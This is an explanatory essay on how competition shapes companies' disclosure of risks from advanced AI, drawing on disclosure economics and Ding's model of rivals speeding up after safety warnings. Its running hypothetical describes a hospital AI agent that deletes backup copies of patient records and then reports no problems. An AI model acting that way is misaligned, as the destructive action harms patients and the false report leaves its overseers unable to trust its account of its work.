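# How commercial competition shapes what companies say about the risks of advanced technologies

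## Who hears a company's risk statements, and what competition changes

Companies that develop a new technology usually learn about its dangers before anyone else, because they run the tests, receive the first complaints and employ the people who know the design. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Much of this never reaches outsiders. What the public hears about a danger therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to say while competing for customers, money and employees.

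Economists and accounting scholars call this decision disclosure. Disclosure is mandatory if the law requires a firm to publish the information, as with the risk section of a share prospectus, and voluntary otherwise. The decision matters most when outsiders cannot easily test a product themselves, as with aircraft software, deep-sea vehicles or a new kind of blood test. It matters now for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because several of them publish warnings about the products they sell.

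### One statement, many readers

Aldwick, an invented company, has built an AI agent that manages hospital computer systems. Two weeks before the launch, its testers find that in 3 of 2,000 trial runs the agent deleted the backup copies of patient records and then reported no problems. A competitor plans to launch a similar product next month, and Aldwick is raising money.

Everyone reads the same statement from Aldwick about the fault. Hospitals may postpone their orders or ask for guarantees. Investors may offer less for the shares, or may take candour as a sign of good management. Regulators may open an inquiry. Aldwick's engineers learn how the company treats people who find problems, and some may leave. Those who do may be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promise not to criticise the company.

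The competitor can tell hospitals about the fault and check its own product for the same one. In *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, Darrough (1993) uses the term proprietary cost for the loss a firm suffers because others can use what it discloses to their advantage. The competitor may also conclude that Aldwick is ahead and speed up its own work, a reaction that Ding (2026) calls pursuit in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

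In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch their systems. Ding observes that defenders learned from the announcement that they had vulnerabilities to fix, while competitors learned that Anthropic had built a model able to find them. The chief executive of OpenAI, a rival developer, called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

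Speaking to several audiences at once can make a company more honest or less. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models when each happens, for claims that nobody can verify and that affect the speaker only through how listeners respond. The speaker knows which of two situations is real, and each of two listeners acts on what she believes. In private, a listener can trust the speaker only if, in both situations, he does at least as well by telling her the truth as by lying. In public, his incentive to tell the truth depends on his combined gains and losses from both listeners' responses.

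Suppose Aldwick's fault is either a small bug or a deep weakness of the whole technology. If only investors are listening, honesty gains Aldwick 5 when the fault is small and loses it 2 when the fault is deep, so it would always call the fault small. If only a company thinking of entering the market is listening, honesty loses Aldwick 3 when the fault is small and gains it 4 when the fault is deep, so it would always call the fault deep to scare the newcomer off. Neither listener should therefore believe what Aldwick says in private. In public, honesty gains Aldwick 5 − 3 = 2 if the fault is small and 4 − 2 = 2 if it is deep, so both listeners can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. If the investors' penalty for a deep fault rose from 2 to 6, honesty about a deep fault would lose Aldwick 2 overall, and neither listener would have reason to trust the public statement.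 Farrell and Gibbons also describe subversion, in which a firm could speak credibly to the capital market alone but loses that credibility when a possible entrant is also listening and the firm cares more about keeping it out.

The model leaves out reputation, which in practice gives companies another reason to tell the truth. Its central idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran the game in a laboratory and found that adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the receiver.

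### The channels

Aldwick could mention its fault in several places. An interview with an executive is the quickest and reaches the widest public, but nobody checks it before it goes out. A system card, also called a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to report its capabilities, safety tests and known problems. Its likely readers are customers and outside researchers. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such practices remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. Research papers give the most technical detail, enough for other scientists to check the work and for rivals to copy it.

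Securities filings differ from all of these because the law requires them. A company with shares on the US market must describe the material risks of investing in it in a section called "risk factors". Legally, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). A company can be held liable for a false statement. Companies can still meet the duty with boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any company and tells the reader little.

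A company can describe risk quite differently in different channels. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A month later Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public share sale, and 93 of its 335 pages were risk factors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought them perhaps the wildest that any company had put before investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the prospectus played the danger down so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. They reached opposite verdicts because Nolan compared it with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz compared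 it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, and both comparisons are fair.

### Four kinds of competition

"Competition" covers several pressures, and they do not all push a company's statements the same way.

Existing rivals sell to the same customers, so a company can lose business to them by revealing anything they can use or by delaying a release. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Bad news about the technology may deter possible entrants, who have not yet built a product. A company that fears entry therefore has some reason to talk about danger, and even to ask for strict rules that newcomers would struggle to meet.

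Companies also compete for capital, and they know that looking slow can frighten investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously? (2025)*, an analysis of US annual reports, finds that competitive risks are among those that firms widely disclose to investors. Many large technology firms write about the huge and uncertain spending they need to stay ahead in AI, and other firms write about the risk of adopting it too slowly. Talking about danger can also help companies raise money. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks it sees in AI.

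Companies also compete for skilled staff. Few people can build these systems, and Anthropic lists the possible loss of key employees among its risks. A company that speaks plainly about a fault may please candidates who want managers to admit problems openly, but lose those who want to join whichever company is ahead.

Researchers find it hard to measure the threat from existing rivals separately from the threat of new entrants. Karuna (2010), in *Discussion of The impact of product market competition*, reviewed one attempt and judged the results inconclusive because each measure of competition could reflect both threats. An industry with four large firms may have little rivalry among the four, or barriers that keep a fifth out, or both. A finding that "more competition" leads to more or less disclosure means little unless the reader knows which kind of competition the researcher measured.

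### Silence, dismissal and exaggeration

To describe the fault plainly, Aldwick would say that the agent deleted backups and misreported the deletions in 3 of 2,000 runs, that the company does not yet know why, and that hospitals should keep separate copies until it does. Aldwick could depart from this account in three ways, and each could be profitable.

Aldwick could say nothing about the risk, in which case the launch would go ahead on time, the investors would sign, and the competitor would learn nothing. Economists use the term "unraveling" for what happens when buyers read silence as bad news, so that every firm except the worst prefers to disclose. Buyers can read silence that way only if firms with good news normally speak up. *Unmitigated? (2026)*, a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, finds that most of them publicly acknowledge none. Outsiders therefore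 cannot tell a company that manages its risks well and keeps quiet from one that does not manage them at all, while companies that do disclose get little credit and sometimes criticism. With so many firms silent, nobody would notice that Aldwick was too, and a boilerplate sentence saying that "software may contain errors" would serve it almost as well.

If a tester's findings reach a journalist, silence no longer works and Aldwick may turn to dismissal, which means rejecting a warning without answering the evidence for it. Its chief executive could remark that people once feared electronic records too, and call the tester a doomer, a mocking term for someone who warns that AI could cause catastrophe. Such remarks are easy to make, and they draw discussion away from the 3 runs in 2,000. They also reassure hospitals and suggest to investors that the company sees further than its critics.

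A company exaggerates when it describes a real danger as larger or more certain than its own evidence supports. Aldwick, for example, could announce that its agent is powerful enough to seize control of a hospital network, that only selected customers may have it, and that the government should license all such products. Customers would hear that the agent is remarkably capable, and a licensing requirement would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. The announcement would also draw attention away from the agent's actual fault, which is mundane and embarrassing. A severe warning that the company's evidence supports is not an exaggeration, even if it also helps sales.

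### When the harm falls on outsiders

Suppose fixing the fault and telling hospitals about it would delay Aldwick's launch by six weeks. Launching without the fix would cause an expected $40 million in damage. Aldwick would bear $6 million of that through refunds and lawsuits, and patients, who never bought anything from it, would bear the other $34 million. If no competitor were close to launching, hospitals would wait and the delay would cost Aldwick $4 million. That is less than $6 million, so Aldwick would do better financially by fixing and disclosing the fault. If a competitor were launching next month, some hospitals would sign with it instead, and the delay would cost Aldwick $12 million, which is $6 million more than it would lose by keeping quiet.

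The competitor's presence reversed Aldwick's decision only because Aldwick did not bear the patients' losses. If it had borne the full $40 million, a $12 million delay would still have been cheaper.

Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which a company's development costs don't reflect all the harm its product does to society. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that people use to create sexual images of someone without consent, which causes the victim psychological and social harm. The same reasoning applies to disclosing risks, since a company has little to gain by announcing harms that will fall on others.

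Allmendinger and colleagues offer evidence that such harms do go unmentioned. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The gap also appears within single companies. In November 2024, a Google chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching disclosure. Alphabet has the same investors and largely the same rivals in both cases, so the strength of competition cannot by itself explain why it disclosed only one of the two risks. Who pays for the harm is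 a likelier explanation, though the researchers could see only what companies disclosed and not what each incident cost them.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds. The experts held governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with the risks, but judged users and the public most exposed to them.

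Some companies try to correct the imbalance through their legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This permits directors to give the $34 million some weight but does not specify how much.

### How to tell whether competition was the cause

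A company that plays down a risk may believe what it says. Aldwick's managers might think that a badly built test caused the three deletions. They might also withhold details for security reasons, because an attacker could use the exact instructions that trigger a deletion. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can legitimately limit what they say about training data to protect intellectual property, competitive advantage and security, but add that withholding this information can also hide bad practice.

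To blame competition for a company's statement, one has to show that the company would have spoken differently under weaker competitive pressure, given the same knowledge of the risk. For a single statement, the best evidence is internal records, such as test results and emails, which can establish what managers believed when they spoke. If they believed what they said publicly, the disagreement is honest, even if they turn out to be wrong. If they did not, a memo that mentions a competitor's launch date or a funding round suggests the motive. A charge of exaggeration likewise requires proof that the company privately thought the danger was smaller than it claimed.

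A company that withholds details because it worries about attackers will usually still share them in confidence with whoever can fix the problem, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with the unpatched flaws. If Aldwick refuses to tell even its own hospitals under a promise of secrecy, security is a poor excuse for its silence.

Timing alone is weak evidence that one company is responding to another. OpenAI expanded a programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. He has firmer evidence from another episode, in which OpenAI itself said that rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere led it to start work, within days, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations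 of fluid flow.

To study whole industries, researchers look for times when competition changed but the risks did not. *Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures (2022)* uses cuts in import tariffs, which expose firms to foreign competitors regardless of what the firms had planned to publish. Such comparisons can show an average effect across hundreds of firms, but not why a particular company kept quiet about a fault. Internal documents can show why, but only for companies whose documents become public, usually after an accident or a lawsuit.

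## When it pays a firm to stay silent about a risk

A firm gains from keeping quiet about a risk only if buyers do not assume the worst. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that under certain conditions buyers will assume the worst, so nearly every firm will voluntarily disclose what it knows, a finding known as the unraveling result.

Suppose firms' products have safety levels v spread evenly from 0, the most dangerous, to 1, the safest. Buyers pay v if they know it, and otherwise they pay the average they expect. Each firm knows its own v and can prove it for free, and buyers know this.

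If every firm kept quiet, buyers would pay 0.5 for any product. A firm with v = 0.8 would lose 0.3 that way, so it would publish its test results, and so would every other firm above 0.5. Buyers would then realise that only firms between 0 and 0.5 were still silent, and would pay those firms 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 would then do better by publishing too, which would lower the price paid to silent firms to 0.125. This would continue until only a firm with v = 0 had no reason to publish.

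The process cannot stop earlier. If all firms below some level T stayed silent, buyers would pay them T/2 on average, and a firm just under T could almost double its price by disclosing its level. This result doesn't depend on firms being honest or on a law forcing them to speak.

Yet *Unmitigated?* found that most of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, so at least one of the conditions must fail in practice. Accounting scholars have focused on two: that disclosure is free, and that outsiders know the firm has something to disclose.

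### When speaking has a cost

Robert Verrecchia (1983) asked what happens if disclosure costs a firm some amount c. Part of c may be the fee for having an outsider check the results. The rest is proprietary cost. For example, to prove its agent safe, Aldwick might have to publish test methods that its competitor could copy.

Let T be the safety level at which a firm does equally well either way. If it speaks, it receives T − c. If it stays silent, buyers lump it together with every firm below T and pay T/2. The two are equal when

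T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

With c = 0.1, a firm discloses its safety level only if it exceeds 0.2. With c = 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, so three firms in five stay silent and each sells its product for 0.3. Once c reaches 0.5, no firm discloses. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* proves the general version, in which the threshold minus the cost equals the average value of the firms below the threshold. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* sets out the original model, in which investors also lower the price for any uncertainty that remains. Silence leaves more uncertainty, so this deduction makes it somewhat less attractive than the simple formula suggests.

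With c = 0.3, buyers pay 0.3 for products whose makers stay silent. Those products are worth 0.3 on average, so buyers don't overpay on average. But they pay the same for a product worth 0.05 as for one worth 0.55, and a hospital that would have avoided the dangerous one cannot tell them apart.

As a group, firms gain nothing from the money they spend on disclosure. The average price across the industry is 0.5 whether or not they disclose, but at c = 0.3 two-fifths of them do, at an average cost of 0.12 across all firms. Smith points out that a firm would therefore like to commit to never disclosing, if it could do so before learning its own results. An industry habit of silence about test results can suit every firm, at least until one with very good results decides to publish them.

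A common criticism of the model is that it assumes every firm loses the same amount, c, by disclosing, whatever the news. Proof of safety may reveal a valuable design, whereas news of a fault gives the competitor's sales staff an argument to use against the firm. These losses need not be equal, and the formula T = 2c holds only when they are.

### When outsiders do not know what the firm knows

Ronald Dye's (1985) model keeps disclosure free, but some firms have no evidence about their products and cannot prove that they have none. A firm with bad results can then stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from a firm with no evidence.

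Take 100 firms, of which half have evidence. The 50 without evidence stay silent because they have nothing to show, and their products average 0.5. Among the 50 with evidence, those below some threshold T also stay silent. There are 50T of them, and their products average T/2. Buyers pay every silent firm the average of the whole group, and a firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking, so

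(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) ÷ (50 + 50T) = T.

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 71 of the 100 firms stay silent, and 21 of them are hiding bad results. A firm that knows its product rates 0.05 can sell it for 0.41. The firms that really have no evidence lose money, because their products are worth 0.5 on average but also sell for 0.41.

If buyers knew that 90 firms in 100 had evidence, the threshold would be about 0.24 by the same calculation. Firms therefore disclose more when outsiders know that they have run a test, even if outsiders do not know the result. Aldwick is protected when it stays silent because hospitals cannot tell whether it ran 2,000 trials or none.

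Smith suggests using Verrecchia's explanation when managers clearly have the information, such as each division's profits, and Dye's when outsiders cannot be sure that managers have it, as with drug trials that finish at unpredictable times. A company developing a new technology can be in both positions at once, because everyone assumes it tests its products but few outsiders know which dangers it tests for.

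Both models also assume that buyers think about what silence means, and many do not. Schmitt and Bruckner (2022), in *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies*, study markets where only some consumers realise that a product may have a defect and only some of those can judge how bad it is. In such markets, more competition does not always make firms more willing to disclose defects. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* uses a related model and finds that even a small fraction of naively optimistic consumers, who buy every product as if it were safe, raises all firms' profits and weakens their reasons to disclose.

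A firm's reputation can partly make up for what buyers cannot see. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a review written with frontier AI in mind, reports that reputation does this less well as competition grows, whether from more firms or more similar products.

However, managers publish bad news more often than the models predict. Smith attributes the gap to the models' assumption that managers care only about the current share price. Managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late.

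### Why a firm may prefer not to test

Firms decide how hard to look for evidence of risk, though the discussion so far has treated that evidence as given. Disclosure rules affect their decision. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a duty to publish test results can lead firms to run fewer tests.

The numbers from Dye's model show why. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish any result above 0.414 and otherwise stay silent and receive 0.414. On average it receives 0.586. A firm that never tests receives 0.414, so testing is worth 0.172. If the law instead requires firms to publish whatever they find, and the authorities can discover hidden results, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested and pay it 0.5. A firm that tests receives its true v, which also averages 0.5. The firm then gains nothing on average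 from testing, so even a small testing cost would deter it.

In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing keeps some value for a firm under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its risk can choose a more profitable price. That value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but lets firms withhold bad results that a duty would make them share with buyers. The model leaves out repairs, which is an important omission for hazards because a firm that finds a fault and says nothing may still fix it.

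A regulator that could order exactly the right tests would avoid the problem, but real rules leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that stricter monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) considers a firm that does not know its supplier's social and environmental record. It finds that the market learns most about that record if the firm may investigate in secret and choose whether to publish the results.

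Strict liability, unlike liability for hiding a result, makes a firm pay for the damage its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers then expect full compensation and stop worrying about the risk, so a bad test result no longer drives them away. The firm still benefits from testing because it needs to know what its products will cost it. If customers can reduce the damage themselves, the firm also has a reason to publish bad news. If Aldwick had to pay for every lost patient record, for example, it would warn hospitals about the risk so that they would keep separate copies.

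A negligence rule makes a firm pay for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms take enough care to avoid liability, so customers bear any harm that still occurs. Firms then have reasons to avoid testing again.

Few firms, however, could pay for a disaster in full. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) studies a firm whose liability is capped below the damage its product could do, and which must decide how much to investigate before launch. The problem for the regulator is that the firm has less to lose from a bad launch than society does. In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte find that a firm not fully liable for the harm may investigate too little, though under some conditions it investigates too much. In 2026 they compared how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect testing. Ding draws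 on that work to warn that differences between what firms published before and after a mandate may reflect changes in which tests they ran as well as which results they reported.

Shareholders can also sue a firm for having kept quiet. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes a result by Dye (2017) in which higher damages can lead firms to disclose less. Investors who expect compensation if a silent firm turns out to have hidden bad news will pay more for its shares in the meantime, which makes silence more attractive. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's own model, managers receive news at unpredictable times between compulsory reports, and higher damages combined with a suitable legal standard of materiality can lead them to publish everything they learn, good or bad.

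### What firms do when competition increases

In theory, proprietary costs keep firms quiet, and competition should raise those costs. Researchers have tested this mostly on financial information, because companies publish so much of it.

Li (2010) tried to separate the effects of competition from existing rivals and from possible entrants. Li combined nine industry characteristics, including market concentration, profit margins and spending on plant and research, into one score for each kind of pressure, and compared the scores with profit and investment forecasts from US companies that stock analysts follow. Firms under more pressure from existing rivals issued fewer forecasts, while firms under more pressure from possible entrants issued more. Competition also made profit forecasts less optimistic and investment forecasts less pessimistic, plausibly because an optimistic profit forecast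 attracts competitors and a large investment plan deters them. These effects were weaker for industry leaders. Karuna's objection that each measure could reflect both threats applies to these results.

*Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures* uses cuts in import tariffs as a cleaner test and finds that competition reduces disclosure. After the cuts, firms became less likely to issue a separate report on social responsibility, and they issued such reports less often and made them shorter. Where competition was stronger, firms were less likely to have the reports checked by an outsider or to follow the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of guidelines. The result held when the researchers measured competition in other ways, including by managers' perceptions. Firms under intense competition also tended to spend more on advertising after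 cutting back their reports, presumably to make up for the loss.

A firm that has to publish can still make its report hard to read. *Does product market competition influence annual report readability?* scored US annual reports with the Bog Index, a computer measure of how difficult a text is, and compared firms in industries that had large tariff cuts with firms in industries that did not. Reports became harder to read as competition rose. The effect was stronger among firms that spend heavily on research or rely on trade secrets, which fits the idea that they were protecting information. It was also stronger where the chief executive's pay depended more on performance. Imports jumped in the year of the cut and rose little afterwards, which indicates that the new pressure came mainly from foreign firms already exporting to the United States.

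The risk-factor sections of annual reports deal more directly with hazards. Researchers examined these sections in US filings up to 2009 and measured industry concentration by the market share of the four largest firms, including private companies. In more concentrated industries, firms wrote more about risk, but their text was more similar to their competitors'. This was also true for risks that ought to be specific to one firm. The researchers concluded that these firms hide information by writing longer boilerplate rather than by writing less.

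In all of these studies, a firm that withholds information is hard to distinguish from one that has nothing to add. Tian and Yu (2018), in *Redact When Competitors Act*, avoided this problem by collecting contracts from which companies had openly blacked out passages. US companies must file their important contracts with the securities regulator, but they can ask to keep parts confidential if publication would harm them competitively. Tian and Yu checked a random sample of 100 such requests and found that all relied on the legal exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

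Companies redacted more information when new rivals sold products similar to theirs, and when products in their market were changing quickly. New rivals had this effect only if they held more cash or carried less debt than the company, which suggests managers worried about competitors strong enough to hurt them. The link between competition and redaction was clear in research and licensing contracts. Companies that redacted when facing a strong competitive threat later gained market share, although Tian and Yu caution against concluding that the redactions caused the gains.

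### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring disclosure by word count, since a long risk section copied from the rest of the industry adds words but tells investors little. If concentration means fewer serious rivals, then the risk-factor study and Li both found that firms under less pressure from existing rivals published more disclosure, but of lower quality. In the readability study, by contrast, more competition produced worse reports. But a firm could easily offer an accurate profit forecast without a readable annual report, or the reverse.

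Concentration is an ambiguous measure of competition. Tian and Yu note that its most common index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, has no clear theoretical link to how hard firms compete. Many researchers assume that concentrated industries have little competition. The risk-factor researchers expected firms in such industries to have more to hide, because a few large companies watch each other closely and respond to each other's plans. Their finding of silence in concentrated industries could therefore mean that firms stay silent when competition is weak or when it is strong.

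Li's finding that possible entrants encourage disclosure and Tian and Yu's finding that new rivals encourage redaction can both be true, because they involve different threats and different information. A gloomy profit forecast may deter a company that has not yet entered a market. It will not drive out a rival already selling a similar product, but that rival could make good use of the terms of a licence.

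Smith argues that whether a firm discloses good news depends mainly on whether the news is also good for its competitors. If Aldwick finds a cheaper way to run its agent, it will publish this, because doing so pleases investors and discourages rivals. If it finds that hospitals everywhere are eager to buy such agents, it may keep quiet, because the news would please investors but attract rivals. Smith describes a model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990) in which a firm discloses such news if a new competitor will probably enter the market anyway, but may hide it if the competitor's decision depends on it.

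*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) examines whether companies mention their patent applications in press releases. Its model predicts that a leading firm also stays silent when competitors' research closely resembles its own, even in markets where it would otherwise gain by speaking. The data support the model's main predictions. An average over many industries combines all of these situations, so it can be positive, negative or near zero.

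### From profits and contracts to hazards

Most of this evidence concerns profits, plans and contract terms, and only some of it applies to dangers. Li's result on entrants may even be reversed for some hazards. If Aldwick announced a weakness shared by every agent of its kind, it might keep newcomers out, but announcing a fault that only its own agent had would show them that the market leader had made a mistake. The findings on existing rivals apply more readily, because a competitor can use a fault report as easily as a sales forecast.

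A profit forecast can be checked against the real figure within a year or so, and managers who exaggerate suffer for it, but a claim that a product will not cause a rare disaster may go untested for a decade. Unraveling, in which firms disclose risks because buyers assume the worst about silence, depends on firms being able to prove what they say, and the absence of a rare danger is hard to prove. It also requires buyers who will pay more for safety, and they have little reason to if the harm falls on outsiders.

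The evidence from redactions is also limited, because the regulator does not allow companies to black out information that is material to investors. Tian and Yu therefore observed only how firms treat less important details. Social-responsibility reports cover subjects more closely related to hazards, but a firm that drops its report hides its good deeds along with its problems, and the tariff study does not show which of these the firm wanted to hide.

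In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) examine what happened after the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for certain medical devices in 2019 and released 6 million previously hidden reports of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions. Innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to what they learned about competitors' devices, and less because they could no longer withhold their own reports. The fall was smaller where devices had no close substitutes. Firms' improvements were more modest than before, but their new devices were safer and of higher quality.

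Bad news about a product is therefore valuable to competing firms, which supports applying the idea of proprietary cost to hazards. However, Kao and Cunningham measured what firms developed after a regulator published the reports, not what the firms would have chosen to publish themselves. The devices also became safer, so information that a manufacturer might have wanted to keep from its competitors protected their patients.

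## What a safety warning reveals to rivals

A safety warning reaches competitors as well as the people it could protect. Ding models how both audiences react and uses this to work out which laboratories will warn and how often their warnings make a rival speed up.

### What each laboratory gains and loses

In the model, laboratory A tests its system and sometimes finds a hazard that it can prove to outsiders. It can then warn the public or stay silent. If it warns, defenders take a precaution, such as patching vulnerable software. The warning proves that the hazard exists but does not state how far A's research has come. A knows whether it is "advanced", meaning it has a lead that a rival could still close. Laboratory B knows only whether A has warned, and decides whether to keep to its research schedule or speed up (pursuit).

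Pursuit is worth V to B if A is advanced and a smaller amount, v, if it is not, because B has more business to win back from an advanced laboratory. Speeding up costs B an amount c. A confirmed hazard adds a further cost h, since rushing dangerous work could cause an accident that hurts B too. After a warning, B breaks even if the probability that A is advanced equals

u = (c + h − v) ÷ (V − v).

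Suppose V is 10, v is 0, and c and h are 2 each. Then u = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, so B gains by speeding up only if it thinks A is more than 40% likely to be advanced. Ding assumes that B would keep to its schedule if it heard no news.

Warning gives A a benefit b, which includes protection from defenders' precautions and any outside reward. A also has a reporting cost, for instance to have the evidence checked or to remove details that would help attackers, and this cost varies between laboratories. If B speeds up, an advanced A loses K and a less advanced A loses a smaller amount, L. When B pursues a fraction x of warnings, an advanced laboratory warns only if its reporting cost is below b − Kx, and a less advanced one only if its cost is below b − Lx.

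Advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often. Suppose two laboratories have the same evidence and the same reporting cost of 0.6, and let b = 1.4, x = 0.5, K = 2 and L = 1. The less advanced laboratory warns because the cost is below its limit of 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The advanced laboratory has more to protect, so its limit is only 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, and it stays silent. This differs from Verrecchia's model, in which the firms with the best products disclose.

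### Why the rival speeds up only some of the time

In this example, 1,000 laboratories have found a hazard, and 600 of them are advanced. Ding writes the advanced share as q, so q = 0.6. Reporting costs are spread evenly from 0 to 5, and the other numbers stay the same.

If B never pursued, every laboratory with a cost below 1.4 would warn. That is 28% of each group, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. This exceeds B's threshold of 40%, so B would want to pursue. If B always pursued, an advanced laboratory that warned would lose 2 and gain at most 1.4, so none would warn. The only warnings would come from 32 less advanced laboratories, which B would have no reason to pursue.

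The equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, lies in between. B pursues half of all warnings. The reporting rate is then (1.4 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.08 among advanced laboratories and (1.4 − 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.18 among the others, which gives 48 and 72 warnings. Advanced laboratories therefore issue 40% of the 120 warnings, the share at which B does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

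In general, B pursues every warning once b reaches

K + (1 − q)u(K − L) ÷ (q − u),

which is 2.8 here. For smaller benefits it pursues a fraction b ÷ 2.8. If q were no higher than u, B would never pursue, because even an average laboratory with a hazard finding would be too unlikely to be advanced.

B need not literally toss a coin. Ding shows that much the same pattern appears if rivals have different costs of speeding up and A does not know B's cost. The main difference is that B's belief then changes slightly when the benefit changes.

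If a law forced all 1,000 laboratories to publish their findings, 60% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories and B would pursue after every report. B pursues less often after voluntary warnings because it knows that many advanced laboratories have kept quiet.

### Rewards for warning and the risk of an accident

Governments might want to pay laboratories to warn, or protect them from lawsuits if they do. Suppose such a reward raises the benefit of warning from 1.4 to 2.1. B now pursues three quarters of warnings, and the reporting rates rise to 0.12 for advanced laboratories and 0.27 for less advanced ones, so 72 advanced and 108 less advanced laboratories out of the 1,000 warn. Warnings rise by half, from 120 to 180, but pursuits more than double, from 60 to 135.

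B's belief is still 72 ÷ 180 = 0.4. The reward encourages advanced laboratories to warn, which makes pursuit more attractive to B, so B speeds up more often until enough of them fall silent again. An official who checked the published warnings would find more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had become faster.

To show how this affects safety, Ding adds an accident that would hurt both laboratories. In the paper's numerical illustration, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. A would lose 25 in an accident, so its own benefit from warning is 25 × 0.03 = 0.75, and any further benefit to A comes from outside. The table applies these figures to the worked example.

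| Outside reward | Total benefit b | Share of warnings pursued | Warnings per 1,000 findings | Accidents avoided per 1,000 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 27% | 64 | 1.24 |
| 0.30 | 1.05 | 37.5% | 90 | 1.35 |
| 0.65 | 1.40 | 50% | 120 | 1.20 |
| 1.35 | 2.10 | 75% | 180 | 0 |

A small reward improves safety because A ignores the losses an accident would cause others and would otherwise warn too rarely. A larger reward provokes so much pursuit that the safety gain shrinks, and once the total benefit exceeds 2.1, warnings make accidents more likely.

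Ding also proves that if laboratories receive no outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident. A laboratory in that position pays to report and accepts pursuit, and all it gets in return is a lower chance of an accident. It would not do so unless the precautions outweighed the pursuit. (If b is no higher than L, as in the table's first row, there is also an outcome in which nobody warns because B would treat any warning as the work of an advanced laboratory. Ding argues that it is unstable, since less advanced laboratories have more to gain by breaking the silence.)

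The guarantee no longer holds if a warning like the one about Claude Mythos Preview also helps to sell the model, because publicity is an outside reward. It can also fail if the precautions protect A's own customers while the faster race endangers people whose losses A does not bear.

### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose laboratories can also report a hazard to defenders without B finding out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so suppose it lowers the accident risk by 1.4 percentage points instead of 3. With the outside reward still at 0.65, the confidential report is worth 1.0 to the laboratory and the public warning is worth 1.4.

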